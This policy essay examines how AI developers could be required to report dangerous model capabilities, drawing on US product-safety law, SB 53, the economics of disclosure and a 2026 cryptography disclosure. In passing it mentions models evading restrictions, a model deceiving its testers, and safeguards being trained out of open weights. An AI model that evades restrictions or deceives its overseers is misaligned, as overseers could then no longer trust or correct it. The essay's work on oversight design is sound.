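Suppose a developer gives an unreleased model 200 tasks. Each asks the model to find and exploit an unknown flaw in a copy of the software that runs water treatment plants. The results are:

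- With safeguards off and one attempt per task, the model succeeds at 24 tasks (12%). The developer's previous model succeeded at four (2%).
- With ten attempts per task, it succeeds at 70 (35%).
- With safeguards on, it helps with 10 of 2,000 disguised malicious requests (0.5%). The developer's target was no more than 1%.

*If the capability is the trigger*, the developer should report, because the model is six times as successful as its predecessor and an attack on a water supply could seriously hurt people. The developer could reply that water companies would also like to find these flaws. That is a good reason to build the model but a weak one for keeping the result from the government, which could help those companies use it.

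*If failed safeguards are the trigger*, the developer doesn't have to report, because the safeguards beat their target. But suppose criminals sent 20,000 such requests a month after release. Even at a failure rate of 0.5%, about 100 would get through, and if 12% of those succeeded, the model would produce 12 working attacks a month.

*If a list is the trigger*, whether the developer must report the result depends on the list's wording. The entry suggested above, on infrastructure software, would cover the result. It would also have covered the previous model, which succeeded four times, so the regulator would notice the sudden improvement only if both reports gave the success rates. A list confined to biological weapons and stolen weights would not cover the result.

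Changing the facts shows where the triggers give different results. The last column assumes that the list covers attacks on infrastructure software but not failed safeguards or manipulation.

| Finding | Capability | Failed safeguards | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original result | Report | No report | Report |
| The same skill, but the developer has not built safeguards yet | Report | No report | Report |
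| No successes in 200 tasks, but the model helps with 10% of malicious requests | No report | Report | No report |
| The model persuades 60 of 100 volunteers to reveal a password | Report | Report only if the safeguards should have stopped it | No report |

The safeguard failure in the third row would do little harm on such a weak model, although the developer would need to fix the safeguards before using them on a stronger one. A sensible rule might use the capability to decide whether a report is due, and the state of the safeguards to decide how urgent it is. A strong model on sale with newly failed safeguards needs a much faster report than the same model in a laboratory.

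### What changes when the product is a model

The CPSC considers how many defective units a company has distributed. In a batch of 40,000 stools, some latches may be weak and others sound, but copies of a model are identical, so if one has a dangerous capability, they all do. A regulator learns very little by counting them, and a single copy in a laboratory may matter a great deal if someone steals it.

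Part 1115 leaves some room to look beyond the number of defective products, since even one can be enough to create a substantial product hazard. For a model, counting copies would be less useful than asking how many people can reach it, how often a harmful attempt works and how much damage one success could do. Because the copies are identical, a developer that runs them on its own servers can also correct them all at once, which Shimano could not do for cranksets its customers already had.

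Misuse is different too. The CPSC's factors refer to "consumer misuse", which most naturally means using a product carelessly or in ways its maker didn't intend. They don't mention owners who deliberately use the product to harm strangers. That question would come up most often with guns, but the Consumer Product Safety Act excludes them, so legislators have little precedent to follow. Harm from careless users rises roughly in line with sales, but one criminal among ten million users may be enough to cause serious harm, and that person won't report the problem to the manufacturer.

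Test results are also harder to interpret for a model than for a latch, which either holds the advertised weight or doesn't, because a model's score depends on how hard the testers tried. In the water example, the success rate was 12% with one attempt per task and 35% with ten. O'Brien and colleagues note that people can draw out further abilities later, for instance by connecting a model to other software or training it a little more. Some of their interviewees pointed out that a test designed for one company's model may not work on another's.

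A regulator therefore needs to know how the developer got its result. For tests of biological skills, Kolt and colleagues suggest reporting the size of the testing team, its members' skills, and any special tools or extra training they gave the model. Anyone comparing two developers' results on cyberattack tests would need the same details.

Sometimes a developer can't lawfully finish testing a dangerous capability. As O'Brien and colleagues explain, the only way to confirm that a model's recipe for a controlled substance works may be to make the substance, which could itself be a crime. A model might also derive classified nuclear information that its testers have no right to possess. These legal limits are a strong reason to borrow the low standard of certainty in section 15(b), because a developer that had to prove the danger first might never be able to report it.

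Finally, a developer that publishes its model's weights can't get them back. Anyone can keep a copy and train the safeguards out of it. The CPSC can order a company to offer a repair, a replacement or a refund, but these remedies work only if customers want them, and a criminal who finds the model useful would not want them.

For an open-weight model, a report is therefore most valuable before release. A reporting trigger based on failed safeguards would be nearly useless here, since the developer knows that users can remove the safeguards. A report after release could still help others prepare. For example, companies that make DNA to order could check their orders more carefully if they knew that a public model was good at designing pathogens.

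### Could developers' own thresholds be the trigger?

A law could require a report whenever a model crosses one of the risk thresholds that large developers already publish under SB 53. Section 15(b) similarly requires companies to report products that fail to meet voluntary standards on which the CPSC has relied. A developer would have little basis to object that its own threshold was too vague, or that a risk it had publicly described as serious was too minor to report.

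But developers would be tempted to set high thresholds, which would make their reports hard to compare. Suppose two developers get the same 35% result on the water tasks. One has a threshold of 25% and must report the result, while the other has a threshold of 50% and need not. The more cautious company would file more reports and might look more dangerous. A threshold could also be ambiguous. If the first developer had not specified the number of attempts, it could cite its 12% result instead and claim that the model was well below the threshold.

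Product law reduces this temptation in ways that an AI law would have to copy deliberately. A heater company doesn't write the heater standard alone, and the CPSC must judge the standard adequate and let the public comment before relying on it. An AI regulator could review each developer's thresholds in the same way before accepting them. But the CPSC has relied on so few standards that its procedure seems too slow for AI. A safer approach would be for the regulator to set default thresholds that apply until it approves a developer's own.

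An AI law should judge a test result by the threshold that was in force when the test began, rather than copy how the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) treats revised standards. When an industry body revises a standard that the CPSC relies on, the CPSC decides whether to adopt the new version. Until then, a company doesn't have to report a product on this ground if the product meets either version. This is fair to a heater company, which can't rewrite the standard by itself. But an AI developer could get a 35% result, raise its own threshold from 25% to 40% and claim to meet the new version.

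Meeting a standard also doesn't excuse a company from reporting other evidence of a hazard. Applied to AI, this rule would make a high threshold less useful for avoiding reports, because a developer might still have to report an alarming result below it. The rule would also help with gradual change. A model that improved from 12% to 24% at attacking water plants over four releases would have doubled its ability without ever crossing a 25% threshold.

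### What researchers have proposed

O'Brien and colleagues base their proposal on a cybersecurity practice in which someone who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a fix before publishing it. Their version has three roles. "Finders", who include developers, hired testers and independent researchers, discover the capability. A "coordinator", ideally a government office, receives and sorts the reports. "Defenders", such as the agency responsible for protecting power grids or the companies that make DNA, can act to reduce the danger.

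Under the proposal, Congress would require developers to report by set deadlines. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the office would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, mainly from the five to ten companies with the most advanced models. That is $8,000 to $80,000 per report, which seems cheap if even one report prevents a serious attack. But O'Brien and colleagues assume that developers would report only a small set of serious findings. The hypothetical developer in section 6, whose models got around minor restrictions 100 times a week, would file more than 5,000 reports a year if each incident counted.

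Warning defenders largely avoids the problem with the knife, because the government can warn the water plants' owners without first deciding that the model is defective. Under section 15(b), a company that reports a hazard usually has to fix its own product. When a developer reports a dangerous capability, the most urgent repairs may be to other people's products, such as the plants' software. O'Brien and colleagues don't solve the problem of definition, though. They took their definition from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, and they acknowledge that it needs to be more precise.

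Kolt and colleagues focus on what developers should share and with whom. Government bodies would receive everything, including details of how a developer trained its model. Independent experts would receive only the information about risks, harms and safeguards. Other developers would receive the same information if they shared their own, which gives them a reason to take part. Dangerous capabilities are a separate category from accidents and near misses, so a developer could report one even if nothing had gone wrong.

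The proposal doesn't settle what should trigger a report. Kolt and colleagues suggest the trigger could be a date, such as a set number of days before release, or a level of risk, which they think may be harder to define. A law could use both. A routine report before each release would give the regulator a chance to spot a finding that the developer had wrongly judged too minor to report separately.

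*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicines, and identifies seven choices that designers of a reporting system must make. One is how far a danger must develop before someone reports it. In the water example, the model's skill is a *hazard* while the model stays in the laboratory. Releasing the model creates a *situation* in which people could use that skill. An attack that fails by luck is a *near miss*, and one that poisons people is a *harm event*.

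Wei and Heim's advice is about systems for reporting "incidents", a word they reserve for near misses and harm events. A dangerous capability comes before either, so their framework helps to locate the problem but can't be used to determine which capabilities developers should report. They also warn that a reporting system can seldom both punish companies and help them learn, because fear of fines discourages people from volunteering information. This is less of a concern when reporting is mandatory, but it matters if legislators also want voluntary reports from outside researchers.

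### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about a real finding of this kind. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had "promptly" told the US government. They said that the weaknesses were mathematical and had always existed, posed no immediate threat to the public, and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers.

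Calling these models defective would be odd, since they had helped to find a defect in something else, which the two companies had not sold and could not recall. A reporting trigger based on capability would have covered the finding, but one based on failed safeguards would have missed it, as no safeguard needed to fail. The list that Kolt and colleagues drew up two years earlier would also have covered it, because it includes evidence that a model can compromise "cryptographic systems or protocols".

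The table applies Wei and Heim's seven choices to section 15(b) and to this disclosure.

| Choice | Section 15(b) | Cryptography disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | Remove hazards and hold companies to account | Give defenders time |
| **Who reports to whom?** | Companies to the CPSC | Anthropic and OpenAI to the US government |
| **Type of incident** | Safety | None yet, but a threat to security |
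| **How far has the danger developed?** | A hazard is enough | A hazard, found before the models' release |
| **Mandatory?** | Yes | The companies cited no legal duty |
| **Is the reporter's identity secret?** | The CPSC knows it and generally keeps reports confidential | The government knew it, and the companies later made it public |
| **What follows?** | Often a recall, sometimes a penalty | Faster replacement of old cryptography, and a pause in research |

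The report seems to have prompted action. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agency also told them to find and remove several older forms of encryption, including some that websites commonly use. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up the change to their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027.

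This closely resembles a hypothetical case that O'Brien and colleagues described in 2024. A developer finds that a half-trained model is unusually good at cyberattacks and tells the government, which uses the model to find and repair flaws in important systems. A year later, a rival country builds a similar model and achieves very little with it. The real case is harder because nobody can patch a weakness in mathematics, so every organization that relies on the weak methods has to replace them.

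The time available may also be much shorter than a year. A source told Reuters that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). If that is right, the head start could be gone by the time a report filed three months late arrives.

Outsiders can't tell how prompt the companies were, because the companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries. One source told Reuters that Anthropic's work on cryptography had been on hold since October, and that AI companies had paused such work at the NSA's request. So the government probably knew about at least some of the findings by then. There may be good reasons to keep the dates from the public, but a law should require developers to give them to the regulator in confidence, as section 15(b) does.

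Secrecy also hurts defenders. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security researcher Soghoian (2026) complains that neither the companies nor the government named the affected algorithms. Experts had to infer them from hints in the official guidance, and Soghoian fears that organizations will rush expensive changes and break important systems. Kolt and colleagues would have developers share this kind of finding with independent experts. But naming an algorithm also shows attackers where to look. The CPSC rarely faces this dilemma, because a public warning that a crankset may snap, for example, doesn't help anyone cause harm.

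Who receives the reports matters for a similar reason. O'Brien and colleagues want their coordinator to be impartial, but the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it could benefit from keeping a weakness secret. The NSA is now considering rules that would give it the first look at significant findings, according to Geo News. The CPSC, by contrast, has no such reason to keep a dangerous crankset secret. A civilian office that received the reports and passed them to the NSA would be easier to trust, provided it could keep them secure.

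The two companies seem to have reported without any legal duty, which is encouraging, but they had unusually good reasons to do it. Their own systems relied on cryptography that they now wanted to replace, and the discovery made their models look impressive. A developer whose safeguards had failed, or whose model had deceived its testers, would have much less to gain by telling the government.

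## Would a reporting duty make developers test less?

A reporting duty could make developers test less, because a company that never runs a test has no bad result to report. It would probably have little effect on tests developers need to sell their models, and more effect on tests meant mainly to find dangers.

### Why not looking can pay

Suppose a developer is considering a $2 million test for a hazard. The test has a 10% chance of a serious finding, which would be worth $60 million to the developer because the developer could fix the problem before anyone got hurt. Reporting the finding would cost $50 million, mainly through a delayed launch and bad publicity.

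| | No duty to report | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a serious finding | $60 million | $60 million |
| Cost of reporting it | $0 | $50 million |
| Expected gain, at a 10% chance | $6 million | $1 million |
| Cost of the test | $2 million | $2 million |
| **Net result of testing** | **$4 million gain** | **$1 million loss** |

With these numbers, the developer tests only if it can keep the result to itself. The duty then makes things worse, because the government still learns nothing and the developer no longer finds and fixes the hazard.

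The government could respond by penalizing developers for hazards they didn't test for. Suppose such a hazard comes to light half the time. A developer that skips the test then has a 5% chance of paying the penalty (10% × 50%). Since testing leaves it $1 million worse off, the penalty must exceed $20 million to make testing the better choice. If only one untested hazard in 20 came to light, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million.

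The current product safety cap of $17.15 million is slightly too low even for the first case, and the maximum of $1 million per violation under California's SB 53 is far too low. The daily penalties in the two federal bills would pass $20 million within about three weeks. But SB 53 requires a report only when a developer discovers an incident, and the federal bills generally require knowledge or a reasonable belief. A developer that never looked for incidents might therefore owe no penalty, even if the maximum were higher.

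Lowering the cost of reporting from $50 million to below $40 million would also work, because the test would then pay for itself without any threat of punishment.

### What the economic theory implies for AI

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) analyze a general version of this problem in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. In their model, each company can pay to learn how harmful its product is. If disclosure is voluntary, companies announce good results and hide bad ones. Customers become suspicious of silence, but they can't tell whether a silent company is hiding bad results or never tested.

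Fewer companies test when disclosure is mandatory, because testing is less valuable to them. A company can no longer hide a bad result, and one that hasn't tested no longer comes under suspicion, because customers assume it would have disclosed any result it had. Polinsky and Shavell show that the public could be better off under either mandatory or voluntary disclosure, and they found no simple way to tell which is better in a given case.

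The paper's argument for voluntary disclosure doesn't transfer well to dangerous capabilities. In the model, extra testing is beneficial because customers hear more good news and buy safe products they would otherwise have avoided. A government worried about biological weapons has much less use for good news than for bad. However, the basic model doesn't account for developers making their AI systems safer after seeing bad results. This benefit matters a great deal for AI, so a reporting duty that reduced testing could still do harm.

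The model also assumes that companies test only to learn about harm. AI developers have other reasons to test. For example, a company that sells a coding model wants to know how well the model finds software flaws. A reporting duty is most likely to discourage tests with little commercial value, such as hiring biologists to spend a month checking whether a model gives dangerous advice.

The result changes if a company must pay for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers then expect full compensation and don't need to know the risk, so the two disclosure rules give companies the same incentive to test. But liability alone isn't enough here, because no developer could compensate the victims of an epidemic, and investigators might never trace the epidemic to the developer's model.

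Polinsky and Shavell add that if the government could perfectly regulate how much companies test, it should also require them to disclose the results. Governments can't regulate testing perfectly, but they can require some tests.

### Requiring developers to look

The CPSC presumes that companies know what a diligent investigation would have found, but mainly once a complaint or other warning gives them reason to investigate. An AI law could go further and presume that a developer knows what a standard set of tests would have shown.

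Such a rule would be easier to enforce for AI than for many products. Investigators can't easily recreate a stool as it was five years ago, but they could run a test the developer had skipped on the original model if the law made developers keep a copy. Investigators would have to use the methods available at the time, since later techniques might reveal abilities that even a diligent developer could not have found.

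The more direct remedy is to require the tests in advance. Bicycle makers, for example, must test whether their brakes work for a 150-pound rider, and mattress makers must test how a mattress withstands a flame over 30 minutes. Polinsky and Shavell point out that these rules are limited, since they don't require makers to test the brakes with a heavier rider, measure how long the brake cables last, or check whether smoke from a burning mattress is toxic.

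A fixed list of AI tests would have similar gaps, and they would appear faster because models change quickly. The list would also have to specify how thoroughly developers must test, or a developer could comply by giving the model a single attempt at each task.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) takes a softer approach. It requires a large developer to comply with the safety framework it publishes, so the developer can face a penalty for skipping a test it promised there. But the developer decides which tests to promise, and the law sets no minimum. If the developer makes a material change, such as dropping an expensive biology test, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Public embarrassment may stop some developers from weakening their tests.

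SB 53's confidential summaries of risks from internal use cover "any assessment" that a developer makes, so a developer that assesses less has less to summarize. Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty triggered only by risk assessments gives companies a reason to skip them or do them badly, unless the law also sets minimum requirements.

Periodic reports can make skipped tests visible. If every developer had to file one each quarter, listing the tests it ran, how much effort it put into them and which standard tests it left out, a developer that stopped looking for biological risks would have to disclose that. Arnold and Llerena also cite an argument from evaluation groups such as METR that developers have less reason to rush an assessment before a launch if the report isn't tied to the launch date.

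Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies anonymize and combine their reports, so that no company suffers for looking carefully for defects. This would work for a government trying to learn about common problems, but not for a regulator checking whether a particular company tests enough, because the regulator needs to know which company filed each report.

### Outside testers

Product law relies on independent laboratories for some tests, particularly of children's products. Because the manufacturer pays the laboratory, the CPSC has to guard against pressure for a favorable result. It can immediately suspend its acceptance of a laboratory if it has credible evidence that someone interfered with the tests and that the products could be imminently hazardous. Under the CPSC's emergency procedure, the laboratory normally has seven days to respond. An AI regulator could license evaluators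 on similar terms.

SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators and, when they release a model, to disclose how far those evaluators were involved, but it doesn't require them to hire any.

Other researchers take a legal risk by testing models without a contract. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, note that developers' terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, which can rule out ordinary safety research. They ask developers to promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules, and to pay rewards for other flaws as well as security bugs. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, also recommend legal protection for outside evaluators, but SB 53 does not provide it.

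Outside testers make it riskier for a developer to skip testing, because they may find hazards the developer chose not to look for. In the example above, if they raised the chance of an untested hazard being discovered from 50% to 80%, the penalty needed to get the developer to test again would fall from $20 million to $12.5 million, which is below the product safety cap.

But they can test only the models they can access. To learn about an unreleased model, the government would need evaluators with a legal right of access, like the verification organizations in the FRONTIER Act, or employees willing to speak.

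### Whistleblowers

The 2008 reform of US product safety law protects employees of manufacturers, distributors and retailers who report violations. SB 53 also bars frontier AI developers from punishing a "covered employee" for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53's transparency rules. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to being fired, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

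Large developers must also provide an internal channel for employees to report anonymously. They must update the reporting employee each month on the investigation and share the disclosures every quarter with officers and directors, except any the employee has accused.

The main weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and sees an alarming result may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report lawbreaking. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) nevertheless credits SB 53 with protecting internal reports and making companies tell staff about their rights. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025)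 is harsher and reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

These protections also work better for hidden results than for missing tests. An employee who has seen a bad result can describe a specific danger, but one who knows only that managers cancelled a test can't say what it would have shown. Cancelling the test breaks SB 53 only if the developer committed to it in its framework. A legal minimum for testing would therefore help whistleblowers too, because skipping a required test would be a violation they could report.

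### Making reports cheaper

Much of the risk a company takes by reporting comes from what other people do with the report. The CPSC reduces this risk partly by letting a company report without admitting a defect. Under its rules, staff should also look favorably on prompt reporting when they decide whether to recommend a company's plan for fixing a product.

Under the Fast Track program, a company that reports a problem and is ready to begin a recall within 20 working days can also avoid the staff's preliminary determination of whether its product is a substantial hazard. Customers get a remedy sooner, and the company avoids an official finding that an injured customer's lawyer could quote.

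Fast Track doesn't excuse a company for reporting late, and the CPSC now plans to check these recalls for late reports too. The checks are fair to companies that reported on time, but they may discourage a company that is already late from coming forward, since a quick recall would no longer make an investigation less likely.

An AI version could spare developers a formal finding if they reported a failed safeguard and either repaired it or withdrew the model within a set number of days. It would be less useful when a model had a dangerous capability but its safeguards all worked, because the developer might have nothing to repair.

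### Does secrecy delay warnings?

Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act generally requires the CPSC to notify a manufacturer, invite its comments and take reasonable steps to ensure that information is accurate and fair before releasing anything that would let the public readily identify it as a product's manufacturer. Congress cut the notice period from 30 days to 15 in 2008, although the 2019 edition of Part 1115 still gave 30. The CPSC can shorten the period further if public health and safety require it.

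Section 15(b) reports get stronger protection. The CPSC generally can't disclose them unless it has filed a formal complaint against the company, accepted a settlement, obtained the company's consent, or found that the product breaks a safety rule or that public safety requires disclosure.

Consumer groups have long criticized section 6(b) as a gag rule. The agency may know that a product is injuring children while parents keep using it, and a company can use the notice period to argue over the wording of a warning or threaten to sue. A manufacturer that refuses a recall therefore has some control over when the public learns of the danger.

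Manufacturers reply that a mistaken warning can destroy sales of a safe product, and that companies report more openly if they don't expect their reports to appear in the news. The second point is persuasive because the CPSC asks companies to report when in doubt, and publishing every report would punish them for following that advice.

Defenders of section 6(b) can also point out that it doesn't prevent urgent warnings, and cite the steep rise Greene and colleagues report in warnings issued without a company's agreement. But that rise doesn't show how long each warning took. The case for secrecy is strong while staff are still working out whether a hazard exists. It is much weaker once they have concluded that it does and the company still refuses to act.

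### Why AI reports need another kind of secrecy

Section 6(b) mainly protects a company's reputation and trade secrets. Reports about AI may also need to stay secret to protect the public, since people could follow a detailed account of how to get past a safeguard.

The danger can extend beyond the reporting company. Longpre and Appel explain that a flaw in one general-purpose model often exists in similar ones. If a regulator published a method of tricking one developer's model, criminals could try it on the others, but if the regulator told nobody, the other developers would be unable to fix the same flaw. Longpre and Appel therefore propose a coordination center that would pass reports to every affected company and agency, and to the public only after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the length of the delay and consider requests to extend it.

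SB 53 protects both companies and the public, but it doesn't treat all documents alike:

- **Published documents.** A developer may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.
- **Incident and whistleblower reports.** These are exempt from California's public records law. The state can pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, after strongly considering the risks.
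- **Summaries of risks from internal use.** These are exempt too, and only state staff with a specific need to know may see them. The provision that lets the state share incident reports doesn't mention the summaries.

The California Legislature justified the exemptions by finding that the reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to keep the reports from the public, but not from federal experts. Arnold and Llerena object that information about unreleased models is "considerably less useful" if it stays inside a state agency, since the federal government would probably lead the response to a serious threat.

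A developer might first describe a dangerous capability in the summaries. If California's emergency office can't share them, it would have to understand and respond to the danger largely alone.

### Would regulators drown in trivial reports?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that sweeping disclosure rules can burden companies and still "not produce information that's all that useful". Thierer was responding to a proposal for a national database of AI incidents and would prefer to focus on critical incidents involving very specific capabilities (Bloomberg Government, *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, 2025).

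The proposal came from the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, and is fairly close to Thierer's position. Caroline Jeanmarie, who directs the nonprofit's US work, would make reporting mandatory only for serious events, such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Companies could report near misses and operational failures voluntarily. But they would then have no duty to report the near misses they most want to hide.

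A law could instead vary how much information a company must report. Arnold and Llerena recommend requiring short reports for a wide range of events and more demanding reports for a narrower range. They would also let regulators stop requiring reports of a type of event once the regulators understand it well.

The hypothetical developer whose models get around minor restrictions 100 times a week would need about five full-time employees to write its reports, at two hours per report. It could easily afford them, but the government office would have to read all the reports. If the developer instead counted minor incidents in a quarterly table and reported only serious ones separately, the office would have just four tables a year to read on the minor ones and could still notice a sudden rise.

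### Could a report be used in court?

Thierer also warns that reporting could expose companies to lawsuits. Jeanmarie replies that a good reporting system reduces this risk, because a company that took part in safety monitoring and made improvements can show that it acted reasonably.

Both could be right about different companies. A developer that reported a failed safeguard and fixed it before release would have useful evidence for its defense. One that reported the failure and released the model anyway would have given the victims' lawyers a dated record of what it knew, and its own lawyers might advise it not to run the test next time.

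Product law partly protects companies that file reports. The CPSC says it does not intend its broad interpretation of "defect" to apply to other areas of law. Congress gave more protection to the separate reports that manufacturers must file about certain lawsuits, and plaintiffs generally can't obtain those reports through the courts.

An AI law could similarly keep the report out of private lawsuits while leaving the underlying test records available to plaintiffs. Protecting the records as well would go too far, because a developer could shield an embarrassing document by attaching it to a report. The threat of lawsuits also gives developers a reason to test, since a company gains more from finding a hazard early if it would otherwise have to pay for the harm.

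### Can the government compel AI companies to disclose?

Laws that make companies publish information can conflict with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. The main AI case so far is over California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law. According to *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026), xAI argued that the law compels it to speak and violates the Fifth Amendment by forcing it to reveal trade secrets.

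Much depends on which of three tests a court applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe them:

- *Strict scrutiny* is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive.
- *Intermediate scrutiny* applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest without being more extensive than necessary.
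- *Zauderer review*, named after a 1985 Supreme Court case, is the most lenient. It covers factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures that aren't unduly burdensome.

In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while the case continued. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models (extract from the ruling in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). But he applied the intermediate test instead of the lenient one, and cautioned that xAI could still win. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The Knight Institute's brief in the appeal, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that transparency laws help people make informed decisions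 as consumers and citizens.

A climate case may be a better guide to how the Ninth Circuit would treat reports about risk. On November 9, 2026, the court let California require large companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It blocked requirements to report suppliers' and customers' emissions and climate-related financial risks. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court saw the risk reports as predictions and value judgments on a politically contested subject, not as facts about a company's business. The ruling is preliminary, and both sides can still argue their case at trial.

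If courts treat AI in the same way, a law requiring developers to report test scores would probably survive a legal challenge. "The model succeeded at 24 of 200 tasks" is a fact about a company's own product, much like its emissions figures. A law requiring developers to say whether a model creates a "materially increased catastrophic risk" is easier to challenge because it calls for a prediction.

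SB 53's public summaries of catastrophic risk assessments fall in between. They contain predictions, but the developer makes those predictions using its own published methods, and the Ninth Circuit has suggested that states can require companies to disclose policies they already have. But California defines "catastrophic risk" and requires the developer to have a framework for assessing it.

Sending reports to a regulator in confidence wouldn't necessarily avoid the constitutional problem. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required online businesses to report on risks to children, even though the reports would have gone confidentially to the state's attorney general. The court objected that the law made businesses give opinions about harmful content. A duty to report specified test results would require much less opinion, so legislators have a constitutional as well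 as a practical reason to base AI reporting triggers on measurable findings.
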